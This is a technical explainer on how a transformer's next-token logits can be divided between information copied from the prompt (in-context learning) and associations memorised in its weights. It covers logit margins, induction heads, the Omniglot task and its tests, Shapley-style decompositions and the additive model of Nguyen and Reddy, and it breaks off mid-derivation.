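# Separating in-context learning from in-weights learning in transformer logits

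## Logits, prompt examples and memorised associations

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current large language models, can draw on both the preceding text and associations learned in training when it predicts the next word. Those associations are stored in its weights, the numerical parameters that stay fixed while the model runs. Researchers have proposed several mathematical ways to divide a single prediction between these two sources. The proposals differ in which quantity they divide and how they handle interactions between the sources.

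Given the prompt "The capital of Poland is Warsaw. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", a model could copy Warsaw from the first sentence or produce it from memory, and the answer would be the same. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) uses a version of this prompt, devised by Yu and colleagues in 2023, that replaces Warsaw with London or another wrong capital, so that copying and memory lead to different answers. Across some 47,000 such prompts and 31 models, the models gave the memorised capital about 30% of the time on average. This percentage doesn't show how much of London's score came from the sentence in the prompt, or how strongly memory favoured Warsaw when the model answered London.

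### Logits and margins

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For every token in the vocabulary it computes a score, the logit, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. With $z_a$ for the logit of token $a$,

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the top and the bottom of this fraction by the same factor and changes no probability. Logits therefore have no absolute scale, a point made in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). A logit of 14 for London means nothing on its own. The difference between two logits does mean something, because the denominator cancels when one probability is divided by the other:

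$$\log \frac{p(a)}{p(b)} = z_a - z_b$$

This difference is the margin between two candidates, measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. If London has a logit of 14 and Warsaw 12, the margin is 2 nats and London is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as probable. For a model choosing between two people's names, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives an average margin of about 3.5 nats, a probability ratio of roughly 33 to 1.

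So it is better to ask about London's margin over Warsaw than about its logit. Suppose, for now, that the contributions of prompt and memory simply add. A margin of 2 nats for London might consist of 5 for London from the prompt and 3 for Warsaw from memory, or of 2.1 and 0.1. The probabilities are identical in both cases, but the division still matters because the two models would respond differently to a change in the prompt's contribution. If that contribution were halved, the first model would switch to Warsaw, with a margin of −0.5, while the second would stay with London at +0.95.

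Probabilities are a worse measure than logit margins of what each part of the model contributes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that a part of the model can easily shift a margin by a fixed amount, but not a probability. With only two candidates, adding one nat to the margin raises a probability of 50% to 73% but raises 95% only to 98%, because the change in probability depends on where the candidate started.

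### Where a logit comes from

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described the transformer as a set of components that add to a running total at each position, called the residual stream. The model first turns each token into a vector, the embedding, which starts the stream at that token's position. Every later component reads from the stream and adds its output to it. These components are attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). An attention head moves information between positions. It assigns a weight to each position up to the current one, takes the weighted sum of what it reads there, and adds the result to the current position's stream. An MLP works on each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the final vector into logits. Because that vector is a sum and the unembedding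 is linear, each component adds a definite amount to each logit, if we ignore a rescaling step that most models apply just before the unembedding.

The simplest stored associations are in the path that skips every layer and connects a token's embedding directly to the unembedding. This path's output depends only on the current token, so it can store only which tokens tend to follow which. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama" following "Barack".

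*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies induction heads in models of many sizes. If token A is followed by token B in a text and A then appears again, an induction head raises the logit of B. This works for any A and B, so it doesn't depend on memorised pairs. In small models, it takes two attention heads in different layers. The first records at each position which token came just before. The second, at the later A, finds the position whose record matches A and copies the token at that position, B, to the output. Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads by running models on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised pairs would not help.

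Elhage and colleagues found that a one-layer model with no MLPs stores associations in its attention heads, of the form "if A came earlier and B is the current token, make C more likely". We therefore cannot tell whether information comes from the prompt or from memory just by checking whether an attention head or an MLP supplied it.

### In-context and in-weights learning

In-context learning (ICL) means answering from information in the prompt, with no change to the weights. In-weights learning (IWL) means answering from an association stored in the weights during training. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the contrast in this form, comparing the rapid use of a few examples in the prompt with ordinary training, which is slow and needs many examples.

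The names can mislead, because the weights carry out in-context learning too. An induction head consists of trained weights, but the prompt has to supply the particular pair A and B. Researchers in the early 1990s had a more literal name for the idea, "fixed-weight learning". *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) traces it from there to a 2001 experiment in which Hochreiter and colleagues trained a recurrent network to do regression from examples in its input. The distinction between ICL and IWL is therefore whether the information about what goes with what comes from the prompt or from the training data.

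*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* reports that transformers trained on controlled stimuli tended to follow simple rules when generalising from information in their weights, but relied mostly on resemblance to particular examples when generalising from the prompt. In models trained on natural language, generalisation from the prompt was also significantly rule-based, so the contrast is not universal.

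Some authors use "in-context learning" more broadly. Olsson and colleagues measure it as the fall in prediction error between about the 50th and the 500th token of a text. This measure includes every way earlier text helps predict later text, such as by establishing the topic, so it does not isolate the use of demonstrations (inputs shown in the prompt with their labels). In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) treat the fall in error and the use of demonstrations as related but distinct measurements, which may involve different mechanisms. Most of the decompositions concern demonstrations.

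### The image-label task

Chan and colleagues investigated why transformers learn in context without being trained to. They built a task that either in-context or in-weights learning could solve, using Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. A training sequence showed eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image, the query, whose label the model had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training. In sequences they called "bursty", the query's character appeared three times among the eight labelled examples. A second character also appeared three times, so that the model could not succeed by naming the most common label. The remaining sequences used randomly chosen characters, and the query's character usually did not appear among the examples.

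On a bursty sequence, a model can get the right answer either by matching the query to a demonstration and copying its label, or by having memorised the label of every character. Training rewards both strategies, and Chan and colleagues could vary the data to see which one the model came to rely on more.

A higher share of bursty sequences strengthened ICL and weakened IWL. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, partly because each character became rarer and harder to memorise. However, IWL developed more slowly with 1,600 characters even at an equal number of exposures to each. Giving each character several possible labels, consistent within a sequence but not between sequences, also favoured ICL. Using twenty different drawings of each character instead of one repeated image made the problem harder, yet it strengthened ICL, which the researchers had not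 expected. The added difficulty hurt memorisation more than it hurt matching.

In these experiments, a gain in one kind of learning came with a loss in the other. The exception appeared when some characters were much more common than others. Chan and colleagues drew characters from a Zipfian distribution, in which the frequency of the character at rank $x$ is proportional to $1/x^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0$, all characters are equally frequent, and the model learned in context but not in weights. With large $\alpha$, the reverse happened. At $\alpha = 1$, close to the value for words in natural languages, one model did both. It memorised the ten most common characters, but never the rare ones, and used the prompt for new characters. Architecture also mattered, since recurrent networks of matched size, trained on the same kind of data, never rose above chance at ICL.

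### The two tests and their variants

Chan and colleagues measured each kind of learning by removing the other source of labels. The ICL test uses two characters that never occurred in training, so the model has no memorised labels for them. Each sequence shows four drawings of each character and assigns the labels 0 and 1 to the characters at random. The researchers compared the model's scores for 0 and 1 only, so chance is one half. The IWL test uses trained characters with their trained labels, but the query's character is absent from the demonstrations. The model must choose among all the labels, so chance is about 1 in 1,600.

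Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) added two variants in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. Shortened examples of all of them follow. In these examples, training always paired character K with label 31, M with 58, P with 7 and R with 12, and never included S or T.

| Sequence | Demonstrations | Query | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursty training sequence | K 31, M 58, K 31, P 7 | K | 31 is correct, from either source |
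| ICL test | S 0, T 1, T 1, S 0 | S | 0 is correct, from the prompt only |
| IWL test | P 7, M 58, R 12 | K | 31 is correct, from memory only |
| Flipped labels | K 58, M 31, K 58, M 31 | K | 58 indicates ICL, 31 indicates IWL |
| Label available to copy | P 7, M 31, R 12 | K | 31 is correct, from memory, with the label itself in view |

The first two tests have become standard, and Kapl and colleagues still used them in October 2026. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) has a version that uses tokens instead of images, with demonstrations for rare tokens but not for common ones. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* (2026), Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield gave a rule-learning version to 530 people, who responded to changes in the training examples much as transformers did.

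### Why the tests do not give shares

Each test measures how well one source does when the other has nothing to contribute. An ordinary prompt offers both, and neither score measures how they combine. Suppose a model gets full marks on both tests and answers a training sequence correctly by a margin of 6 nats. The demonstration may have contributed 5 nats and memory 1, or the reverse. Or the model may suppress memory whenever the prompt contains a match, in which case all 6 came from the prompt. Accuracy is the same in all three cases, because a margin of 0.1 and a margin of 10 both count as one correct answer.

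Chan and colleagues found that a model can be capable of in-context learning without always using it. Their model with $\alpha = 1$ did very well on the ICL test when they compared only the two labels in the prompt. When they included all labels, its accuracy fell because it often output a label that was not in the prompt. They concluded that a model can process a sequence through both in-context and in-weights learning without either result clearly determining the output.

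The flipped-label test comes closer to separating the two sources because it makes them favour different labels. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer and found that, from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, it could use both demonstrations and memorised pairings. Over that period, its answers on flipped prompts shifted from the demonstrated label to the memorised one. However, a flipped prompt shows only the sign of the margin, as in the London and Warsaw example.

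*Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) defines its ICL score as the mean of accuracy on new characters and accuracy on trained characters with permuted labels. The model has no memorised labels for the new characters, but its memorised labels for the trained characters conflict with the prompt examples. A model that uses the prompt examples perfectly except when they conflict with its memorised labels, which it then always follows, would score near 100% on the first test and near 0% on the second. Its ICL score would be about 50%, far from its accuracy on either test.

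The tests can also miss a source. The 2025 network plainly relied on memorised pairings, but it could use them only when the correct label appeared somewhere in the prompt, so it barely rose above chance on the standard IWL test. A researcher using only that test would have concluded that the network had memorised almost nothing. Conflict prompts can lead to the opposite mistake. Small models in the study by Fouilhé and colleagues almost never gave the memorised author of a book when the prompt named a false one, which looks like strong reliance on context. But without any false statement, the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters named the right author 0% of the time, so they had no memory for the context to override.

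A result on one prompt also can't safely be generalised to another. In Pythia-2.8B, the rate of answers taken from the prompt rose from 29% to 93% when Fouilhé and colleagues inserted about 128 tokens of unrelated prose on plant cells between the false statement and the question. The same kind of filler lowered the rate in several models from other families. The true shares are specific to a model and a prompt, and finding them requires a rule for dividing the logits themselves.

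Singh and colleagues (2023) found that ICL can also fade with further training and give way to IWL, even while the training loss keeps falling and the demonstrations would still suffice for the task. Two 2024 papers each built a decomposition partly to explain that decline. Nguyen and Reddy's *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* adds two logits, and Chan, Chen and colleagues' *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning* mixes two predictors.

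## What a split has to specify

Adding two logits and mixing two predictors are both rules for combining something from the weights with something from the prompt. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking through the Learning Plateaus of In-context Learning in Transformer*, wrote down a general form that covers such rules:

$$f(x, s) = g_{\text{comb}}\big(g_{\text{weights}}(x),\ g_{\text{context}}(s)\big)$$

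Here $x$ is the query, $s$ is the set of demonstrations and $f$ is the model's prediction. The function $g_{\text{weights}}$ takes only the query, $g_{\text{context}}$ takes only the demonstrations, and $g_{\text{comb}}$ combines their outputs into a prediction.

Any model can be written in this form, because $g_{\text{weights}}$ can return the query unchanged, $g_{\text{context}}$ can return the demonstrations unchanged, and $g_{\text{comb}}$ can be the entire model. The form constrains the model only once we fix $g_{\text{comb}}$, for example as addition.

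Fu and colleagues did not fix it. They called the decomposition conceptual and said that they could not find the specific form of the two inner functions. Their transformers learned to label pictures of simple 3D scenes that vary in six factors, such as the object's colour, its shape and the colour of the floor. In each sequence, one hidden factor determined the labels, so the same query picture could have label 1 when colour counted and label 3 when shape did. For this task they derived the ideal predictor:

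$$P(y \mid x, s) = \sum_{v,\,m,\,e} P(y \mid v, m, e)\; P(v \mid x)\; P(e \mid s, m)\, P(m \mid s)$$

where $v$ stands for the factor values in the query picture, $e$ for the hidden factor and $m$ for the mapping from factor values to labels. The first term is 1 if the mapping gives label $y$ and 0 otherwise. Fu and colleagues assign $P(v \mid x)$ to the weights and the last two terms to the context. These terms multiply. When the mapping varies from sequence to sequence, the query picture alone says almost nothing about its label, and the demonstrations say little about the label of a picture the model has not received. Nearly all of the prediction depends on the two jointly.

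Fu and colleagues measured the two components with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors. The weights score was a probe's accuracy at recovering the six factor values without demonstrations, and the context score was its accuracy at recovering the hidden factor from 39 demonstrations. In-context accuracy stayed flat for longest in models whose weights score stagnated or fell during training. An extra training loss on the factor values shortened this plateau, while one on the hidden factor barely helped. This is good evidence that reading the query well matters for in-context learning. The probe scores don't divide a logit, because they measure how well information can be decoded from a vector, not how many nats it adds to a label's logit. The weights component is also a description of the query, not a remembered answer, and Fu and colleagues distinguish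 it from in-weights learning.

### Why a sum has many splits

Suppose that $g_{\text{comb}}$ is addition, so that the logit of each token $a$ is a context part plus a memory part:

$$z_a(x, s) = C_a(x, s) + M_a(x)$$

The context part depends on both the query and the demonstrations, because copying a label requires matching the query to a demonstration. Even with the rule fixed, the parts are not unique.

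One reason is that the parts, like the logits, have no fixed zero point, so only the difference between Warsaw's memory part and London's could be meaningful.

That difference is not fixed either. Take any function $h_a(x)$ of the query, add it to the memory part and subtract it from the context part:

$$M'_a(x) = M_a(x) + h_a(x), \qquad C'_a(x, s) = C_a(x, s) - h_a(x)$$

Shifting an amount between the context part and the memory part leaves their sum the same for every prompt. For example, a margin of 2 nats for London could be split into 5 for London from the prompt and 3 for Warsaw from memory, or into 2 for London from the prompt and nothing from memory. The observed logits are the same under both descriptions, so the split needs a convention. One convention sets the context part to zero when the prompt has no demonstrations, which makes the memory part equal to the logit for the bare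 query. Another makes the context part average zero over all sets of demonstrations. If demonstrations raise a label's logit by 1 nat on average, whatever they contain, that nat belongs to context under the first convention and to memory under the second.

A term for the interaction brings more freedom. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, illustrated this with logical AND, which equals 1 only when two binary inputs are both 1. As the product $X_1X_2$, it looks like pure interaction. But it also equals

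$$0.25 + 0.5(X_1 - 0.5) + 0.5(X_2 - 0.5) + 0.25\,T$$

where $T$ is 1 if the inputs agree and −1 if they differ. Now each input has a substantial effect of its own. Lengerich and colleagues choose between such versions by leaving in the interaction only what separate effects cannot explain. To do that, they have to specify how often each combination of inputs occurs.

### A four-cell example

Suppose a prompt correctly states that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and a researcher could measure Warsaw's margin over London with and without each source.

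| Warsaw's margin over London (nats) | Fact not in the weights | Fact in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| No statement in the prompt | 0 | 1 |
| Statement in the prompt | 2 | 2.5 |

If the effects of the two sources added, the margin with both would be 3 instead of 2.5. The interaction is what remains after subtracting the separate effects, $2.5 - 2 - 1 + 0 = -0.5$. It is negative here because recall from the weights adds less to the margin when the model can already copy Warsaw from the context.

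The prompt's share of the 2.5 margin depends on how we measure it. Deleting the statement from the full case lowers the margin from 2.5 to 1, which suggests a share of 1.5. Adding the statement to the prompt of a model that lacks the fact raises the margin from 0 to 2, which suggests a share of 2. With either method, the shares for the prompt and the weights don't add up to 2.5.

| Rule | Context | Memory | Total |
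|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each source from the full case | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Add each source to the empty case | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 1.75 | 0.75 | 2.5 |

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a cost or gain among players. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes players joining one at a time in random order, with each receiving the average change it makes on joining. With two sources there are two orders, so context gets the average of 2 and 1.5, memory gets the average of 1 and 0.5, and each absorbs half of the interaction. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies a short list of conditions, including that the shares add up to the total and that a player who never changes the outcome gets nothing.

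However, Shapley shares don't show the interaction. A model with margins of 0, 0.75, 1.75 and 2.5 in the four cells has the same shares and no interaction, but deleting the statement would leave it with a margin of 0.75 nats instead of 1. A model with margins of 0, 0, 0 and 2.5 has shares of 1.25 each, although neither source raises the margin alone. The labelling task of Fu and colleagues is close to this case.

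Some questions don't need all four cells. In *When Thoughts Become Memory*, Chlon and Huang (2026) ask whether new data should go into a model's prompt or, through further training, into its weights. They measure how many bits each option saves, relative to the original model, in predicting held-out queries. Each source is therefore credited with its gain over having the new data in neither place. They don't test the two together, so the comparison can't show whether they interact.

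### Obtaining the cell without memory

Deleting a statement from a prompt is fairly easy, but the model has to process the rest of the prompt again because, as Chlon and Huang point out, the stored vectors at later positions already contain information from the deleted text. Deleting a demonstration also removes its form as well as its content, so they pair this with deleting something that has the same form but is irrelevant to the query.

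Removing a memory is harder than removing context, because the memory came from the training data and has no location in the input. Researchers have used a different model, a different query or a damaged copy of the same model, and each method tests a different counterfactual.

The most literal method is to train a model without the fact. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, defined the memorisation of a document $x$ as

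$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big]$$

where $S$ is a random part of the training data, $A(S)$ is the model trained on it and $M$ is the model's accuracy on the document's tokens. For each of three datasets they trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, every one on a random quarter of the documents. *TRAP* (2026) makes do with two models trained on complementary halves of the data, which gives an unbiased but noisy estimate.

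Both methods remove single examples, but a fact like Poland's capital appears in many documents. Zhang and colleagues found low scores for templated texts with many near-copies, because the other copies remained in training. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates removing the influence of particular examples from removing a whole concept. In practice, it may be impossible to list every example of a concept. A model can also generalise to an answer it never trained on. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that a model trained without the withheld questions in TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors, still got many of them right. The margin in the empty cell may therefore be well above 0, and a split has to specify whether such generalisation counts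 as memory.

Unlearning algorithms avoid retraining by modifying the finished model, but the result can be a misleading substitute for a retrained model. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) found that most of the algorithms it tested on an image classifier came close to the retrained model's accuracy. But the one with the smallest average accuracy gap differed most from retraining in the features it used for the forgotten images. Adding a fact is easier than removing one. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compares a model that never trained on certain documents with a copy fine-tuned on them. Running both models with and without the relevant text would cover all four combinations of training and context, though only for facts learned in fine-tuning.

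Another approach keeps the model and changes the query to an item that was not in training, as the standard ICL test does with new characters. In the Warsaw example, a researcher could replace Poland with an invented country. But this also removes everything else the model associates with Poland, such as its language and its other cities. The model is then answering a different question, so the result matches the missing cell only if the model uses the prompt the same way for familiar and unfamiliar names.

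Ablation keeps both the model and the query, and replaces the output of a component that seems to hold the memory. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) point out that the replacement deletes information but can also insert false information, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant replacement that does the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, with a task that requires choosing between two people's names. For the median component, the constant they found did 11% as much damage as zero, 33% as much as the component's average output, and 18% as much as its output on another prompt. Most of the importance that the usual methods assigned to a typical component therefore came from the replacement value.

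There may also be no fixed set of memory components to ablate. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that the same component can favour the remembered answer on one input and the prompt's answer on another.

### Three meanings of "contribution"

Even with every cell measured, the question "how much did memory contribute?" can mean three things. Suppose a stored association has strength $s$. Neuron A adds $2s$ nats to Warsaw's margin, and neuron B, in a later layer, takes A's output as input and subtracts $s$ nats from the margin.

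The correct attribution depends on the question being asked. In terms of the function the model computes, the association contributes $s$ nats, because the margin equals $s$. In terms of what each component wrote to the logit, which is what direct logit attribution measures, A contributed $2s$ and B contributed $-s$. In terms of the effect of removal, removing A lowers the margin by only $s$, because B's contribution disappears too, and removing B raises it by $s$.

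Neurons like B exist in real models. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. The researchers weakened and then reversed the signal from these neurons in steps, and measured how the contributions of 81 later directions (neurons or similar units) changed. Of these, 52 opposed the signal roughly in proportion to its strength, and 16 reinforced it. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B went from opposing the verdict by 2.1 nats to supporting it by 3.9. Earlier work called such changes after ablation self-repair, as if other components began to compensate for the loss. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the opposition was already there and that ablation merely releases it. The measured effect of removing a neuron also depends on whether its output is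 replaced with zero, an average or its value on another prompt, because each replacement changes the signal by a different amount.

Two models can give identical logits on every prompt even if their components produce those logits differently. So writing the function as the sum of a context term and a memory term doesn't show that separate parts of the network handle context and memory.

### Scale, baseline, interaction and range

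Whether two sources interact depends on the scale. Suppose the logit margin between two candidates is 0 with neither source, 1 with memory alone, 2 with context alone and 3 with both, so the contributions add exactly. The corresponding probabilities are 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. Memory alone adds 23 percentage points and context alone adds 38, but together they add 45 rather than 61, so the sources interact strongly in probabilities even though they don't interact in logits.

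The baseline is whatever stands in for a missing source. Sundararajan and Najmi show that different baselines give very different Shapley values, despite the proof that the Shapley value is unique. In one of their examples, the output is $y^2$, and a second input, $x$, does not affect it. In the data, however, $x$ equals 5 only when $y$ does. If we handle a missing input by averaging over all cases that match the known inputs, $x$ receives half the credit, because knowing $x$ reveals $y$. The same could happen with prompts and memory, since texts that name a country's capital usually name the one the model has memorised.

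A split must also specify whether it reports the interaction separately, divides it between the sources or assigns it to one of them, and which inputs it averages over. In the four-cell example, the statement in the prompt adds 2 nats without the memory and 1.5 with it. If the model has memorized half of the facts in a test set, the average is 1.75 nats. On a test set where the same model has memorized 90% of the facts, the average is 1.55.

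*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes these choices explicit for a related problem, models that answer questions about images from habit. Such a model may still answer "yellow" when asked about a banana that is visibly not yellow. The scale is how close the model's answer probabilities are to those it gives from the text alone. The baseline masks the question and the image but keeps the instructions, Shapley values divide the interactions among the pieces of text and image, and the inputs are multiple-choice questions. On a benchmark of such questions, accuracy was 96% in the tenth of cases with the lowest bias scores and 15% in the tenth with the highest.

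## Adding a memory logit and a context logit

Nguyen and Reddy published a simple additive model in 2024. One part reads only the query and produces a memory logit, another copies labels from the demonstrations and produces a context logit, and the prediction depends on their sum. They wanted to explain why small transformers switch sharply from memorising to in-context learning as the number of training pairs grows. They argued that in their network the outcome depends on which kind of learning is faster, rather than on the network running out of capacity to memorise.

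### The task and the transformer

Nguyen and Reddy simplified the image-label task of Chan and colleagues. Before training, they generated $K$ items, each a random vector of 63 numbers, and randomly labeled each one +1 or −1. A training sequence contains $N = 100$ demonstrations drawn from these items, each a single token that holds an item and its label. The query repeats one of the hundred items with the label left blank.

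As in the original task, the network can therefore copy the answer from the prompt or memorise it. The researchers measured ICL and IWL with versions of the standard tests.

Their transformer has one attention layer followed by a three-layer MLP. The MLP turns the sum of the query's vector and the attention output, $u$, into a single logit $z = \phi(u)$. One logit is enough for two labels:

$$p(+1) = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

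so $z$ is the margin of +1 over −1 in nats. When $K$ was far below about 10,000, the network memorised the labels and did not learn in context. When $K$ was far above 10,000, it learned in context and did not memorise.

### The independence assumption

The MLP in this transformer receives the query and the attention output already added together, so it could combine them in any way. However, the query alone contains everything needed to recall a label, and the attention output contains everything needed to copy one. Nguyen and Reddy therefore assumed that each produces its own logit:

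$$z = z_{\text{MLP}}(x_q) + z_{\text{ATT}}, \qquad z_{\text{ATT}} = w \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{e^{\beta\, x_j \cdot x_q}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{\beta\, x_k \cdot x_q}}\; \ell_j$$

where $x_q$ is the query, and $x_j$ and $\ell_j$ are the item and label of demonstration $j$. The dot product $x_j \cdot x_q$ is close to 1 for the query's copy and close to 0 for every other item. The match strength $\beta$ therefore makes the copy's share of attention about $e^\beta$ times that of any other item. The output strength $w$ is the number of nats that a label adds when it receives all the attention. If the copy has label $\ell_c$ and the other labels sum to $S$, the context logit is

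$$z_{\text{ATT}} \approx w\, \frac{e^{\beta}\ell_c + S}{e^{\beta} + N - 1}$$

Suppose that $w = 4$, $\beta = 5$ and $N = 100$, that the copy's label is +1, and that the other 99 labels sum to −1. Since $e^5 \approx 148.4$, the copy gets 148.4/247.4, or 60%, of the attention, and the context logit is $4 \times 147.4/247.4 \approx 2.38$. If the MLP's memory logit is +1, weakly favouring the right label, the total is 3.38 and the probability of +1 is 0.97. If the memory logit is −1, weakly favouring the wrong label, the total is 1.38 and the probability of +1 is 0.80.

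| Case | Context logit | $p(+1)$, memory logit +1 | $p(+1)$, memory logit −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.38 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Equal attention to all items ($\beta = 0$) | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 demonstrations, other labels still summing to −1 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Every label in the prompt reversed | −2.38 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Changing the memory logit from −1 to +1 adds 2 nats in every row, but raises the probability by 17 to 46 percentage points, depending on the row. With 1,000 demonstrations, the same match strength gives the copy only 13% of the attention, so copying adds much less. The labels of the other demonstrations also add noise. The sum of 99 random labels is typically about +10 or −10, which moves the context logit in the first row by about 0.16 nats.

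In this formula, the memory logit does not depend on the demonstrations. The context logit depends on the labels of items that resemble the query, but $w$ and $\beta$ are the same for all items, so copying adds the same number of nats whether the query item is memorised or new. Because the sum comes before the sigmoid, a confident memory reduces the effect of copying on the probability but not on the logit.

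These premises also determine how much of the logit comes from each part, which addition alone does not. Reversing every label in the prompt reverses the sign of $z_{\text{ATT}}$ and leaves $z_{\text{MLP}}$ unchanged. The memory logit is therefore the average of the logits for the original and reversed prompts, and the context logit is half their difference. In the example, the two logits are 3.38 and −1.38, so the memory logit is 1 and the context logit is 2.38. A researcher could apply the same calculation to the outputs of a real network. If the assumption holds, the average for a given query should be the same for any set of demonstrations.

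### What the model leaves out

Nguyen and Reddy call this smaller model phenomenological and stress that they did not derive it from the transformer. They removed the rescaling step before attention and reduced the query, key and value matrices, each 65 by 65, to the two numbers $\beta$ and $w$. The largest change is that everything attention contributes goes straight to the output, whereas in the transformer it first passes through the MLP.

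This matters because an MLP does not generally preserve sums. Its units are ReLUs, which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged. A unit that receives −1 from the query and 2 from attention outputs 1. Given each input separately, it would output 0 and 2, which sum to 2. The architecture permits interactions of any size, so if a trained transformer is nearly additive, that is a result of training.

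The analysis also treats different items as exactly orthogonal. With vectors of 63 numbers, the dot product of two different items is typically about 0.13 in size. Nguyen and Reddy expect their theory to break down when $N$ is large enough. The smaller model still reproduces the sharp switch at a critical $K$ and the sudden onset of ICL during training. It also reproduces the later loss of ICL when they regularise its attention parameters.

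### The earlier two-layer model

In an earlier paper, *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, Reddy (2024) suggested that a network learns the two solutions separately. Reddy trained a network with two attention layers followed by an MLP classifier. Items and labels were separate tokens, so copying a label required a two-layer induction head. Nguyen and Reddy put each item and its label in one token, so the network no longer had to link each label to the item before it, and one layer was enough.

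Reddy reproduced the main findings of Chan and colleagues in this network, including the effects of the number of classes and of repeated classes in the prompt. A simpler model replaced both attention layers with two parameters, one for each step of the induction head, and showed the same dependence on the data. Its classifier still received the query and the retrieved label side by side and could combine them freely. The later paper further assumed that the memory and context logits add.

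To explain the trade-off between ICL and IWL, Reddy proposed that the network learns each at its own rate until little loss remains. More classes slow memorisation, and more copies of the query's class in the prompt speed up ICL. Once the network could copy, memorisation stopped because there was almost no error left to learn from. The same network could learn both if some training sequences required ICL and others required IWL.

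Reddy also explained why ICL appears so suddenly. Let $b$, $a$ and $c$ be the strengths of the first attention layer, the second and the classifier. The margin of the correct label over the other labels in the prompt is then

$$z = c\,\frac{e^{y} - 1}{e^{y} + 2N}, \qquad y = a\,\frac{e^{b}}{e^{b} + N}$$

With $N = 8$, $a = 8$ and $c = 10$, the margin is 0.8 nats when $b = 0$ and 9.9 nats when $b = 5$. These stages, called "nested logits" in the paper, are successive steps in one computation, not terms in a sum. Even if memory and context add, the steps within the context part do not, and the network gains little from one step until the others are in place.

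The network got past this obstacle by first learning an easier task, guessing one of the labels in the prompt. With 32 possible labels and eight in each prompt, this raised accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8. It also strengthened the classifier, and the two attention layers then formed quickly. When Reddy made every label appear in every prompt, which removed this intermediate gain, only two of six runs learned to copy reliably.

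### How two added logits compete

For a query with correct label $\ell_c$, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\ell_c\,(z_{\text{MLP}} + z_{\text{ATT}})\big)$$

The derivative of this loss is the same for both logits, and its size is $\sigma(-\ell_c z)$, the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. This probability starts at one half. If the memory logit alone supplies 4 nats for the right label, the probability falls to 0.018, and the gradient reaching the attention head is 28 times smaller. Each logit leaves the other's value unchanged but reduces the error from which both learn. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* proves, for a different small transformer, that a finished memorisation circuit shrinks the gradient for ICL by a factor that depends on the data.

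Nguyen and Reddy then worked out what happens early in training, when $w$ and $\beta$ are small:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\big(e^{\beta} - c_2 w\big), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\, w\, e^{\beta}$$

Here $c_1(t)$ is the probability that the MLP alone gives to the wrong label, averaged over the $K$ items. It starts near one half and falls towards zero as the MLP memorises. The quantity $c_2$ also depends on the MLP and lies between 0 and 1.

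Progress is slow at first because an untrained attention head gives the copy only one hundredth of the attention, hence the factor $1/N$. As $w$ grows, $\beta$ grows faster, and a larger $\beta$ speeds up the growth of both through $e^\beta$, so ICL appears suddenly after a long flat stretch. During that stretch, memorisation slows ICL, but the context logit is still too small to affect the MLP and slow memorisation.

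### When in-context learning arrives

If $w$ starts at zero and $\beta$ at a small value $\beta_0$, the time $\tau$ at which the network acquires ICL satisfies

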